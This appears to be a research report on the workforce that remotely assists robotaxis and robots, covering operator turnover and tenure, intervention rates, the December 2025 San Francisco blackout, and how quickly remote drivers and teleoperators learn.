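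Gatsby's operators may be better prepared because they clean real homes, where nobody has arranged the mess and they can't undo a mistake such as breaking a plate. But they control the robot from the start of the job, so they know what it has just done. An operator who later moved to taking over from autonomous robots would still have to learn to step in partway through a task.

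## How long operators stay

No company that employs remote operators appears to have published its turnover rate or how long its operators typically stay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey didn't ask about either, even in its follow-up questions, and none of the seven companies volunteered a figure. They almost certainly have the figures, because payroll records show when each person starts and leaves, although Waymo might have to get the dates for operators in the Philippines from its vendors.

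Outsiders can only estimate how long operators stay. They have a little indirect evidence about operators, and better figures for call-centre agents and military drone crews, whose jobs are similar in some ways.

### Clues about operators

The closest thing to direct evidence is a TaskUs marketing case study about its delivery robot pilots. Absenteeism at the client's previous supplier suggests that the supplier lost a lot of staff, because people who often miss work are often about to leave. TaskUs reports an 89% satisfaction score among its pilots, but it doesn't say how many left, and a satisfaction survey leaves out anyone who has already quit.

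Investors sued TaskUs, alleging that it misled buyers of its shares in 2021 by claiming "low attrition" when many employees were leaving, according to BFA (2025), a law firm that represented them. The firm announced a proposed settlement of $17.5 million, which doesn't establish that the allegations were true. The allegations concerned the whole company rather than its robot pilots, but they are still a good reason to ask how a vendor defines turnover before relying on its figure.

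Some operators may be hired only for short periods. In *Robots don't run themselves*, Bower (2026) says robot companies commonly split their workforce evenly between a stable core of trained employees and flexible staff for trials, new sites and special projects. If the same split applies to teleoperators, half of them could be on short assignments. But Bower gives no data, and he is president of HireArt, which makes its money from contract staffing. He is writing about technicians and other on-site workers, who may be easier to hire for a few months than teleoperators who need a certificate.

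The companies' letters to Markey are more reliable, but they mostly explain why an operator might have to leave. Motional and Zoox dismiss people who break their drug and alcohol rules, and Waymo gives random tests to 45% of its agents every three months. May Mobility dismisses agents who keep making serious mistakes. Such dismissals lower average tenure but may well leave a centre with better operators.

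Court filings, union material and layoff notices could contain firmer evidence. In a wage dispute, for example, an employer may have to list everyone who held a job and the dates they worked.

### Contact centres

Contact centres are the obvious comparison for operators in the Philippines, because Waymo's vendors and Astro Robotics probably recruit many of the same people as contact centres do. Both want good English, and Astro values call-centre experience.

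The best figures come from a yearly survey that the consultancy Willis Towers Watson conducted for the Contact Center Association of the Philippines. Agents resigned at a rate of 36% in 2021 and 31% in 2022, according to The Philippine Star's *Contact centers post slowing attrition rate* (2024). Other agents left involuntarily, which normally means through dismissal or redundancy, at a rate of 14.1% in 2022, and 9.9% abandoned the job by staying away without leave, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Attrition rates in PH contact center firms continue to go down*.

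*Causes, Warning Signs, and Solutions for Call Center Attrition Rate in BPO*, a blog post by the outsourcing firm Unity Connect, puts total turnover for 2022 at 45%, the sum of resignations and involuntary departures. If the underlying survey counted job abandonment separately from both, the total was about 55%.

What has happened since is less clear. Manila Bulletin's *PH contact center firms continue to post slowing attrition rates* reported that resignations fell to 19% in 2023 and largely credited working from home, but that figure is preliminary and covers only the first half of the year. If 19% of agents resigned in those six months, the yearly rate was about 38%, which is higher than in 2021. Resignations fell only if the surveyors had already converted the 19% to a yearly rate.

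Figures for American call centres are much less reliable. Piton-Global's *What is the attrition rate in Philippine call centers*, another industry blog post, repeats average attrition rates for 2024 of 45–50% at outsourced centres and 30–35% at in-house ones, but doesn't make clear which country they describe or what they count. It also cites a study that found a rate of only 18% among full-time agents. The rates probably vary so widely because they define attrition differently, so none of them is a sound basis for estimating how long Aurora's or Tesla's operators stay.

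### Drone crews

The US Air Force has employed remote operators for far longer than any robotaxi company. In its drone crews, a pilot flies the aircraft from the ground and a sensor operator controls its cameras and other sensors. In 2020, Air Combat Command, which runs many of these crews, expected to replace 30% of its drone pilots each year because of attrition, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020).

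That was a planning estimate, not a count of people who had left. It may include pilots who moved from the drone force to other Air Force jobs.

*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Air Force had had fewer drone crew than its authorised number since 2016, although it offered them extra pay to stay. Officials worried that sensor operators in particular would leave for well-paid private jobs. The career was also too new for the Air Force to have enough historical data to predict how long pilots would stay. An outsider's estimate for robotaxi operators deserves little confidence if even a service with complete personnel records couldn't make that prediction.

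GAO also found a shortage of instructors. The Air Force had based its estimate of how many it needed on an old course of 49 training days, but the course had grown to 83 days, and the main training unit was short of instructors even by the old estimate. Officials temporarily shortened the training to cope. A robotaxi company that relies on experienced operators to teach newcomers could have the same problem, because when those operators leave, it has to train their replacements with fewer instructors.

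| Workforce | Period | Rate | What the rate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine contact centres | 2021 | 36% | Resignations | The Philippine Star |
| Philippine contact centres | 2022 | 31% | Resignations | The Philippine Star |
| Philippine contact centres | 2022 | 45% | Resignations and involuntary departures | Unity Connect |
| Philippine contact centres | First half of 2023 | 19% | Resignations, preliminary | The Philippine Star |
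| Outsourced call centres, country unclear | 2024 | 45–50% | Undefined | Piton-Global |
| US Air Force drone pilots | 2020 | 30% a year | Expected replacements | C4ISRNET |

### How well the comparisons fit

Call-centre turnover is a good guide to turnover in the Philippine operations, because Astro's operators earn about as much as call-centre agents and so give up little pay by switching jobs. Unity Connect says that outsourcing firms in the Philippines poach each other's staff aggressively and that many agents treat their first job as a stepping stone. Turnover seems likely to be lower among the American operators at Aurora and Tesla, who are employed directly, but neither company has disclosed what it pays them.

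The 2022 turnover rate could also be too high for 2026, because operators may now have fewer offers elsewhere and would then probably stay longer. The Philippine outsourcing industry's trade body once expected 2.5 million jobs by 2028 but now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. The industry had 1.90 million jobs in 2025, so the lower end of the forecast would be a decline.

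All these jobs involve shift work. Many Filipino call-centre agents work through the night for American customers, as some of Waymo's agents may, and drone crews provide surveillance 24 hours a day. Call-centre agents can sometimes work from home, which may help contact centres keep staff. Waymo's vendors can't offer this because their agents work on a restricted floor where they can't have their phones.

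Remote robot operators' work is probably easier to bear in some ways than that of call-centre agents or drone crews. Most don't deal with angry customers all day, and none fires weapons. GAO noted high stress and heavy workloads among drone crews in earlier reports, so some pilots may have left for reasons that don't apply to someone checking whether a lane is closed. But the people in Manila who watch shop robots could be more bored than call-centre agents, who at least have someone to talk to.

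Career prospects also differ between drone crews and outsourced agents. GAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Workforce* found that the Air Force had promoted drone pilots and sensor operators at about the same rates as their peers. According to Unity Connect, an outsourced agent's prospects often depend on a single client's account. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can't join its senior team. These limits suggest higher turnover among outsourced agents than among drone crews, who also can't simply resign in the middle of a term of service.

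The biggest difference may be that a remote operator's job can disappear when the software improves. TaskUs warns investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that clients may end contracts early or decline to renew them. A whole team could then leave within a month, after years of normal turnover.

Outsourcing also makes turnover rates harder to interpret. If TaskUs moved 50 robot pilots to a food-delivery client's help desk, its own turnover rate wouldn't change, but the robot company would lose 50 trained operators. Conversely, an agent who moves between two vendors that serve the same robot company counts as a departure for one of them, although the robot company still has the agent's experience.

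Yearly turnover of 30% to 55% seems plausible for vendor-run centres in the Philippines, with 45% as a middle estimate. For operators employed directly by American companies, a reasonable guess is 20% to 35%. Both ranges are judgements based on other jobs, and very little evidence supports the American one.

### From turnover to tenure

A simple formula for tenure combines turnover with growth. Suppose operators leave at a constant yearly rate L, whatever their tenure, and headcount grows at a constant yearly rate g. Both rates are continuous, so turnover of 40% means L = 0.4, and headcount that doubles every year means g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

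A centre with N operators must hire (L + g)N people a year, of whom LN replace leavers and gN are additional staff. Now take the people it hired *a* years ago. The centre was smaller then by a factor of exp(−ga), so it hired proportionally fewer people, and only a share exp(−La) of them are still there. Multiplying these together gives the distribution of tenure among today's staff:

density of staff at tenure a = (L + g) × exp(−(L + g)a)

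It follows that

mean tenure = 1 / (L + g)

share with tenure below t years = 1 − exp(−(L + g)t)

L and g appear only as a sum, so growth dilutes experience exactly as much as turnover at the same rate does.

| Case | L | g | Mean tenure | Under six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady headcount, 40% turnover | 0.40 | 0 | 2.5 years | 18% |
| Headcount doubles yearly, nobody leaves | 0 | 0.69 | 17 months | 29% |
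| Headcount doubles yearly, 40% turnover | 0.40 | 0.69 | 11 months | 42% |
| Growth of 4%, 45% turnover | 0.45 | 0.04 | 2 years | 22% |

Operators at a company that doubles its staff every year and loses no one are therefore less experienced than those at a company of constant size that loses 40% a year. Training makes the shortage of experienced operators worse. If a course lasts 60 days, as at Motional, about 16% of the staff in the third case would be in training at any time, compared with 6% in the first.

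The last case roughly describes Philippine contact centres, if turnover is still what it was in 2022. Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reports that they grew from 1.62 million to 1.68 million full-time employees in 2025. It describes this as more than 60,000 new agents hired, but that is only the net increase. With 45% turnover, the centres would have hired about 800,000 people to end the year with 60,000 more. Many of those hired would have come from another centre, but nearly all of the inexperience in such an industry still comes from replacing people who leave.

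Robot companies are growing faster. Astro Robotics roughly doubled its staff in 22 months, which makes g about 0.38. If its turnover were 45%, as in the contact centres, mean tenure would be about 14 months and a third of its staff would have worked there for less than six months. Astro's actual turnover could be much higher or lower.

The formula also assumes that both rates have held for a long time, so it overstates mean tenure at a young centre. If a centre opened at full size two years ago and has had 40% turnover ever since, its mean tenure is about 17 months, not the 2.5 years the formula gives, because nobody has worked there for more than two years.

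The formula no longer applies if better software allows a company to stop hiring. The mean tenure of the remaining staff then rises by a year every year, as long as veterans and recent recruits are equally likely to leave. If the company instead ends a vendor's contract and starts again elsewhere, it loses all the tenure at that centre at once.

#### When people leave

New recruits often quit within weeks because they dislike the shifts or can't do the work. Those who stay past the first few months tend to stay much longer.

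A centre with 100 posts, no growth and 40 departures a year hires 40 operators a year. If half of these recruits quit after three months, they fill only about five posts at any time. The other 95 posts are held by operators who stay longer, and only 20 of them leave each year, so they stay for 4.75 years on average. The table compares this centre with two others that have the same turnover.

| When people leave | Mean tenure | Under six months | Over three years |
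|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 2.5 years | 18% | 30% |
| Half of recruits at three months, the rest at a constant rate | 4.5 years | 14% | 51% |
| Everyone at exactly 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 20% | None |

Two centres can both have 40% turnover even if half the operators at one have worked there for over three years and nobody at the other has. Early departures waste training but barely reduce the staff's overall experience. It is a bigger problem if operators leave just as they become good at the job, which could happen if other robot companies recruit them or their employer promotes them into engineering.

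A centre can also easily understate its turnover by leaving out early departures. The centre in the second row could report a rate of 21% instead of 40% if it excluded everyone who quit within three months.

With the even split between core and temporary operators that Bower describes, mean tenure would be misleading. If 20% of core operators left each year and temporary ones stayed for four months on average, mean tenure would be 2.7 years, but 44% of the staff would have been there for less than six months. A request for help could go to someone with five years' experience or to someone who started a few months ago. A company that wanted to be open about experience would do better to publish the share of operators in each band of tenure.

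### What companies do to keep people

Aurora's bonuses and shares are the clearest financial reasons to stay. Companies usually hand over shares in stages over several years, so people who leave early forfeit some, but Aurora didn't describe its terms to Markey. Moving former vehicle operators into the job may also help, because it gives people who already know the trucks a reason to stay when they are no longer needed on board.

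Waymo's Event Response Team gives American agents a more senior job to work towards. This is a good way to retain skill, because agents who join the team keep handling live problems, including harder ones. Astro hopes to promote operators into support and engineering, but those jobs lack this advantage. Waymo told Markey that its local mechanics, test drivers and other operations staff have a "pathway to long-term careers in the AV industry", but it did not say this of its remote agents.

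Some companies also try to make the work less tiring. Waymo checks its agents for mental overload and lets them log out for a break whenever they are fatigued. At May Mobility, managers take tired agents off live work without disciplining them. TaskUs says it added daily check-ins and managers on the floor, and rotated pilots who showed early signs of exhaustion. Starship lets its operators choose their own shifts, which probably suits students. However, people who take a job because it fits around their studies may leave when they graduate.

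None of these companies has published evidence that its measures keep people longer. TaskUs comes closest with its attendance figures, but a pilot with perfect attendance can still resign after four months. The companies could fairly easily compare one-year retention among recruits hired before and after a change in pay or shifts.

The Air Force's experience suggests that money alone may not be enough. It offered several kinds of retention pay to drone pilots and bonuses to sensor operators, yet remained short of both. The payments may still have helped, since the shortage could have been worse without them and the Air Force was also recruiting too few people. C4ISRNET reported that from 2015 to 2019, the Air Force met its target for new drone pilots in only one year and never met its target for new sensor operators. GAO found that the Air Force had no overall measure of whether its recruitment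 and retention efforts were on track, and recommended that it create one.

The Air Force also tried to change the job. Its drone units had been in constant combat since 2007, with no time set aside for anything else. In 2017 it approved a policy that would alternate periods of combat with periods for training, education and leave, but it didn't expect to implement the policy fully until 2024, because it first needed to recruit and keep more people. Regular time away from live requests might persuade a robot company's operators to stay and would let them practise, but a centre that is already losing people could likewise lack the staff to cover for them.

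## How many interventions, and of what kinds, an operator meets

Operators who stay for years get better at the job only if they have interventions to learn from. Markey asked the seven vehicle companies how often operators help, per mile or per trip, and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. None of them gave a figure, so outsiders have to use staffing and mileage to estimate how many interventions each operator handles.

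### Why the companies withhold the rates

Waymo told Markey that its rate of requests is a trade secret because it would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argued that the number of requests reveals little about its software, since the cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility claimed confidentiality too, and wrote that its rate changes too quickly for past figures to be a guide and that companies measure sessions so differently that a comparison could mislead. Nuro warned that details in a public letter could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information. Tesla did not answer the question and cited trade secrets for any information it had left out. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing on anything proprietary. Motional and Zoox did not give a rate or explain why.

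Cruise's figures support May Mobility's point about comparisons. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company, wrote on an internet forum that staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), a copy of a CNBC article, quotes him under a headline that sounds much worse. Both figures can be true if the sessions were short. A car that averages 12 mph takes about 22 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2–4% of that is roughly 27 to 54 seconds. Vogt added that the cars resolved many of these sessions before a person had looked at them.

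A regulator could deal with this by choosing one definition, and California's utilities regulator has nearly done so. It collects data on "stoppage events", in which a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that it still claims confidentiality for this data in its quarterly reports. The measure would also miss the requests that agents answer within seconds, which make up most of the job.

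The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants the intervention rate because it would indicate how autonomous the vehicles are. But interventions also give operators practice, so if better software lowers the rate, a company may look better to Markey while its operators get less experience.

### An estimate for Waymo

In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week. About 70 agents were on duty at any time, which comes to about 11,760 agent-hours a week, or one agent-hour for about every 340 miles of driving. An agent therefore covers about 2,700 miles in eight working hours, and the number of requests the agent receives depends on how far the cars travel between requests.

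The last column of the table assumes that the software resolves 80% of requests before the agent answers. Waymo says only that the software resolves the "vast majority".

| One request every | Requests per ride | Requests per agent per shift | Interventions per shift, if software resolves 80% first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 2 | 544 | 109 |
| 50 miles | 0.2 | 54 | 11 |
| 500 miles | 0.02 | 5 | 1 |

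The true figure is probably between one request every five miles and one every 500, because neither extreme fits the staffing very well. At one every five miles, each agent would get a request every 53 seconds on average, and more often in busy periods. At one every 500 miles, 70 agents would share about 48 requests an hour. Waymo says it uses its request data to set staffing, so it is unlikely to pay 70 people for so little work, even allowing for peaks and for collisions that take much longer to manage. This estimate is a judgement about how a sensible company would staff its centres, not a measurement.

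These are also averages across agents with very different jobs and shifts. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend an hour on one crash. Fewer people ride at four in the morning than in the early evening, so agents on the night shift may get fewer requests unless Waymo schedules fewer agents then.

The February figures are out of date. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, compared with just over 400,000 across all its cities in February. There appears to be no newer public count of agents. If Waymo had kept the same staff while its mileage doubled, each agent would cover 680 miles of driving an hour, but requests would double only if the software had not improved.

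### An estimate for shop robots

Telexistence's robots make mistakes about 4% of the time, and each operator manages 50 robots in a shift, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Remote Filipino Workforce Rescue Famed Japanese Convenience Stores*. The 4% could refer to the items a robot handles or to its working time, and the two readings imply very different numbers of interventions.

Suppose first that the 4% figure refers to items. Robotics and Innovation's *Telexistence restocking robot rolls out to hundreds of Japanese convenience stores* says a robot restocks up to 1,000 bottles and cans a day. At that rate, fifty robots would make 2,000 mistakes a day. With one operator on each of three eight-hour shifts, each operator would face about 667 mistakes, or one every 43 seconds. Nobody could put on a headset and recover a can that often for a whole shift. Either the robots handle far fewer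 than 1,000 items a day or they recover from most of their mistakes without an operator.

The second reading is more plausible. The Star's *Robot arms are replacing shelf stockers in Japan's convenience stores* (2022) reports that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day per shop. If robots work as fast as people, 50 of them work a total of 50 to 150 hours a day, and 4% of that is two to six hours of help. Divided among three shifts, that would be 40 minutes to two hours per shift. If a recovery takes two minutes, the operator handles 20 to 60 a shift and spends the remaining six hours or more watching.

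Even that estimate may be too high, because the staff appears larger than 50 robots per operator would require. With one robot in each of 300 shops, that ratio needs six people on duty, or about 25 full-time staff to cover the whole week. Human Progress reports that around 60 people monitor and control the robots. If all 60 did this work full-time, each person on duty would have about 21 robots, which cuts the estimate to between 8 and 25 interventions a shift. Some of the 60 may be supervisors or may work for other clients, and some shops may have more than one robot.

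Whatever the number, most of these interventions are probably similar, because the robot does one job, restocking refrigerated shelves with bottles and cans from a track behind them. An operator could become very good at recovering dropped cans within months and still have seen few other kinds of problems.

### Volume and variety

An operator can handle many requests without ever meeting a particular kind. Suppose someone answers 23,000 requests a year, or about 105 in each of 220 shifts. At Waymo's staffing, this would mean one answered request every 26 miles. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests would come up 2.3 times a year on average, and the chance of not meeting it in a given year would be exp(−2.3), or 10%. A kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 would come up 0.23 times a year on average, and the chance of not meeting it in a given year would be exp(−0.23), or 79%.

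The calculation assumes independence: every request has the same chance of being the rare kind, whatever came before it and whoever answers it.

Turnover makes the gaps in a whole staff's experience larger. If a kind of request reaches each operator λ times a year, someone with a tenure of *a* years has never met it with probability exp(−λa). Averaging this over the distribution of tenure in a centre with turnover L and growth g gives

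share of current staff who have never met it = (L + g) / (L + g + λ)

| Share of requests | Cases per operator per year | Never met in a full year | Staff who have never met it, 40% turnover | The same, if headcount also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23 | Almost nobody | 2% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 | 10% | 15% | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.23 | 79% | 63% | 83% |

Turnover and growth matter most for the middle row, because almost all operators meet the more common kind of intervention soon after starting, and most never meet the rarest kind, even at a stable centre. For a kind that comes up twice a year, doubling the staff every year roughly doubles the share of operators who have never seen it.

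Any one rare kind of request may not deserve much worry, but there are many such kinds. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, an article in Communications of the ACM from about 2019, includes an example from Michael Sayre of the Singapore company Cognicept Systems. A drunken wedding guest put a hotel delivery robot in the lift and took it to his room. The robot sent strange error codes, which Cognicept's staff understood only when they checked the video. No training course would cover this specific situation, and operators don't need it to.

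Suppose there are 500 such kinds, each making up 1 in 100,000 requests. Together they account for 1 request in 200, so the operator in the example would get about 115 a year, or one every second shift. Those 115 cases would include about 103 different kinds, so roughly nine times in ten the operator would be facing a kind they had never handled. They would meet rare problems regularly but hardly ever build up practice with any one kind. They could, however, develop a general way of working, such as checking the video before trusting an error code.

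### What changes the mix

The kinds of request that operators meet also change over time, mostly because the software improves. At Motional, unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The seven letters contain no other figures on what operators deal with.

The shares alone are not enough to tell whether Motional's agents now get more varied practice or just less of it. Of every 100 interactions in 2022, 90 involved static obstacles. If the other kinds still occur at the same rate per mile, the mileage that produced 100 interactions in 2022 now produces only about 11, fewer than one of them involving a static obstacle. Agents would then have lost nearly nine-tenths of their practice and gained no variety. But if the same mileage still produces 100 interactions, the other kinds have grown from 10 to 94, and agents get about nine times as much practice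 with them. Motional would need to publish the total number of interactions per mile in each year to show which is the case.

A Motional agent who started in 2022 learned the job largely by helping vehicles past parked vans and misplaced cones. Much of that experience is with situations the vehicle now handles alone. Tenure is therefore an even weaker guide to relevant experience at a company whose software is improving quickly.

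Routing requests by certification concentrates the rare kinds among fewer agents, though the fleet meets them just as often. At the example rate, Waymo's whole fleet would generate about eight million answered requests a year, shared among roughly 350 full-time agents. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 would come up 800 times a year. If Waymo sent all 800 to 35 certified agents, each would get regular practice, handling about 23 a year instead of 2.3, but the other 315 agents would handle none. This is worthwhile as long as the software labels the requests correctly and enough of the 35 stay.

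An outsourcing company that serves several clients can also expose its operators to more kinds of robot. Sayre said that robots fail so rarely that it takes 300 to 500 of them to keep one operator busy, so Cognicept pooled robots from different companies. Bilge Mutlu, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warned in the same article that constantly switching between types of robot could burn operators out.

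#### The San Francisco blackout

The independence assumption fails badly when the same problem affects many vehicles at once, as in the power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some sent a confirmation request first, a precaution the company had introduced when its fleet was much smaller.

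The requests caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. they rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo says that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently by counting stops as cars, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area.

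Because of the backlog, a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

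A surge gives experience only to the agents who happen to be at work. Suppose all 800 of a year's cases of some 1-in-10,000 kind arrive in one evening. About 70 agents are on duty and handle 11 each, while the other 280 handle none. So 80% of the staff go the whole year without a case, compared with 10% if the same 800 cases arrived independently.

The agents who did work that evening may not have learned much of lasting use. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces this kind of request. Confirming that a junction was clear was also probably easier than making decisions about the fleet, such as when to suspend service and which cars to move first. Smith noted in a commentary for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before they could free the rest. Waymo's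 software gives an agent one request from one car at a time, which doesn't prepare agents to work out that order. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", and managers probably had the most to learn from it.

### Whether replayed events can replace live experience

Rare problems come up far more often across a fleet than for any one operator. In the Waymo example, a type of problem that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests reaches a given agent about once in four years, but the company 80 times a year. Waymo already logs these requests, so every agent can practise on those 80 cases if somebody finds and labels them.

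Practice on recorded cases would take little time. An agent who spent an hour a month on them, at a minute each, would get through 720 a year. If these were spread evenly over 100 rare kinds, the agent would see each kind about seven times a year, 30 times as often as in live work.

Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla already use real events in training, but none of them says how many rare events each agent sees. Waymo and Tesla also don't say how they choose the events. May Mobility reviews its records for sessions that an agent could have handled better. A library built only from those sessions would leave out rare events that an agent handled well, which are just as useful to colleagues who have never seen such events.

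Replay should work best for teaching trainees to recognise what a scene is. A trainer can show a police car that is closing the road, then one that is just badly parked, and correct the trainee straight away. Live work rarely supplies such pairs close together, and an agent whose car drives off after a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. Each recording also needs a reliable answer, because trainees could learn the original agent's mistake if that agent's decision is the only evidence.

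Training sessions are less useful for practising how to notice that something is wrong, because people know that the trainer has chosen difficult cases and look for the catch. On shift, an agent may see a fire hose that the software has labelled as debris after 60 cases of real debris. A company could imitate these conditions more closely by adding recorded cases, with no link to a real car, to an agent's ordinary queue at quiet times and without warning. The agent would have to treat each one as live, and the company would learn how well its staff handle rare requests they aren't expecting.

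Recordings are less useful for training operators in direct teleoperation. A recording of a robot dropping a can shows the operator what went wrong, but it doesn't respond to the joysticks. To practise the controls, operators need a simulator with realistic physics or, more simply, a spare robot and some cans to practise with.

Shared case reviews, in which a team discusses something that happened to one member, are cheaper than simulations but give less practice. Still, 50 people can learn from one review that a wedding guest might carry off a robot. The reviews that the companies describe in their letters have narrower purposes, such as coaching individual agents or, at Aurora, improving the company's product and policies. Tesla already reminds staff to get enough rest at weekly all-hands meetings, where it could easily add a discussion of one case.

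Outsourcing can limit what companies learn from interventions. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, said in the Communications of the ACM article that a company which hands its interventions to a third party loses direct knowledge of when its robots need help. The vendor, in turn, may have no right to keep the client's recordings, which leaves it only the memories of its remaining operators for training new ones. A contract should therefore give both sides access to the recordings.

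Preparing for an evening like 20 December requires an exercise in which hundreds of requests arrive together, the hotline is ringing and someone has to decide whether to stop the service. Replaying requests one at a time would not be enough. SFMTA points out that emergency planners often build such exercises from reviews of past events, and San Francisco wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to take part. The city also wants the stoppage data, because it can't reconstruct the evening accurately without knowing where the cars stood and for how long. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. An exercise based on that day could have exposed the hotline's weakness six months before the blackout.

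## How much practice remote intervention takes to learn

The most detailed measurements of how people learn to drive a road vehicle remotely come from Vay, a Berlin company whose car-sharing service in Las Vegas uses remote drivers. Two studies from 2025 follow its drivers through their first few hundred kilometres on city streets. Ole Hans, the lead author of both, works for Vay, which supported the research. The studies are still more informative than anything the robotaxi companies have published, because they relate drivers' mistakes to distance driven.

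### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) describes a two-phase training course. Trainees already have a driving licence and several years on the road, so the first phase teaches the control system. They take theory classes and matching practical lessons on private ground, where they get used to the delay, weak connections and the car's automatic safe stop. Once they can control the car well enough, they move to public roads with a safety driver on board. The second phase teaches the local area, including its busy stretches, awkward junctions and places where the network may drop out.

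Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 14,292 km driven by 25 trainees. They counted 183 takeovers by the safety driver that were caused by something the trainee did or failed to do, excluding those caused by technical faults or other people's bad driving. These takeovers became much rarer over the first 400 km, with the largest drop before 200 km, and the rate levelled off at 400 to 500 km. A companion paper, *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), reports the same pattern.

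At the speeds the trainees averaged, 200 km takes about 11 hours, 400 km about 19 and 500 km about 24. These figures include only driving time, so the whole course takes longer. Most of the mistakes were fairly mild. In 104 cases the trainee would have made someone else react without an emergency manoeuvre, or would have committed a minor traffic violation. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage.

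Some of the improvement may not be due to learning. If all 25 trainees had driven the full 800 km that the study allowed for, they would have covered 20,000 km in total. Some may have left, or joined too late to finish. If weaker trainees tended to leave early, the later part of the curve is based on better drivers.

The other study covers 14 drivers and 24,222 km. Harsh braking, steering and acceleration became less frequent over about the first 600 km, or roughly 28 hours at the same speeds. The distance covered per minute levelled off at about 400 km. Drivers differed a lot, and some were consistently more efficient than others.

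Some Vay drivers still found braking difficult after more than 1,000 km of remote driving. In a questionnaire, 11 of 19 drivers called it a challenge, and 15 of the 19 had driven that far, so at least seven of those 15 found it hard. Remote drivers have to judge braking from the picture and the instruments. Drivers also had trouble with taking turns at speed and with pedestrians and cyclists. One driver with over 3,000 km of experience described having to concentrate constantly because "you never know exactly what will happen next".

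Hans and colleagues also tried to measure the value of local training. Drivers who had it went about 110 km between harsh left-hand steering movements, compared with 19 km for those who didn't. But repetition or easier streets could explain much of the difference. The trained group drove 1,833 km in an area with only 9 km of streets, covering each stretch about 200 times on average, while the untrained group drove 1,670 km in an area with 1,767 km of streets. A comparison of two kinds of local training has a similar weakness. Drivers who studied the area road by road braked less harshly than those who practised typical scenarios, but people with over 500 km of experience did 77% of the driving in the road-by-road group, against 9% in the other.

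All of this was routine driving in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. Shi and colleagues distinguish continuous remote driving, in which a person drives the whole trip, from event-based remote driving, in which a person drives the car past one problem and its software then resumes control. Vay's drivers drive continuously, so they have followed the road up to each junction, whereas a Tesla operator takes control of a car that is already stuck. The plateau therefore indicates how long people need to learn the controls and the streets. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar failures, and neither study measured how quickly someone can take over.

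### Robot arms and humanoids

People who control robot arms and humanoids also improve fast, and several experiments ended while operators were still improving. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of operators practised a flipping task and its reverse in four blocks. Their time on the flip, which was harder than the reverse, fell by about 25% per block, from a median of 81 seconds in the first to 39 in the last. All eight failed attempts were on this flip, five of them in the first block. Times on the reverse started at about 30 seconds and showed no clear trend.

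People who are skilled at a task by hand still have to learn to do it by remote control. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared nine surgeons and residents with seven novices on a task with an eye-surgery instrument. The surgeons no longer improved when they worked by hand, as expected with a familiar tool, but both groups improved steeply at the remote controls. Completion time there fell by 27 seconds per trial and hadn't levelled off by the fourth trial. Experienced drivers who become remote drivers probably also need practice at the remote controls, as the surgeons did.

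Practice helps with some parts of a task more than others. In *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), novices made 20 planned attempts to change a surgical instrument using a humanoid robot. They soon became much faster at attaching and detaching the instrument, but showed no clear improvement at moving the robot into position over a longer distance. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of steering such a complex robot with hand controllers. If they are right, better controls would help more than a longer course. The learning curves include only successful attempts, so they don't show whether practice made failures rarer.

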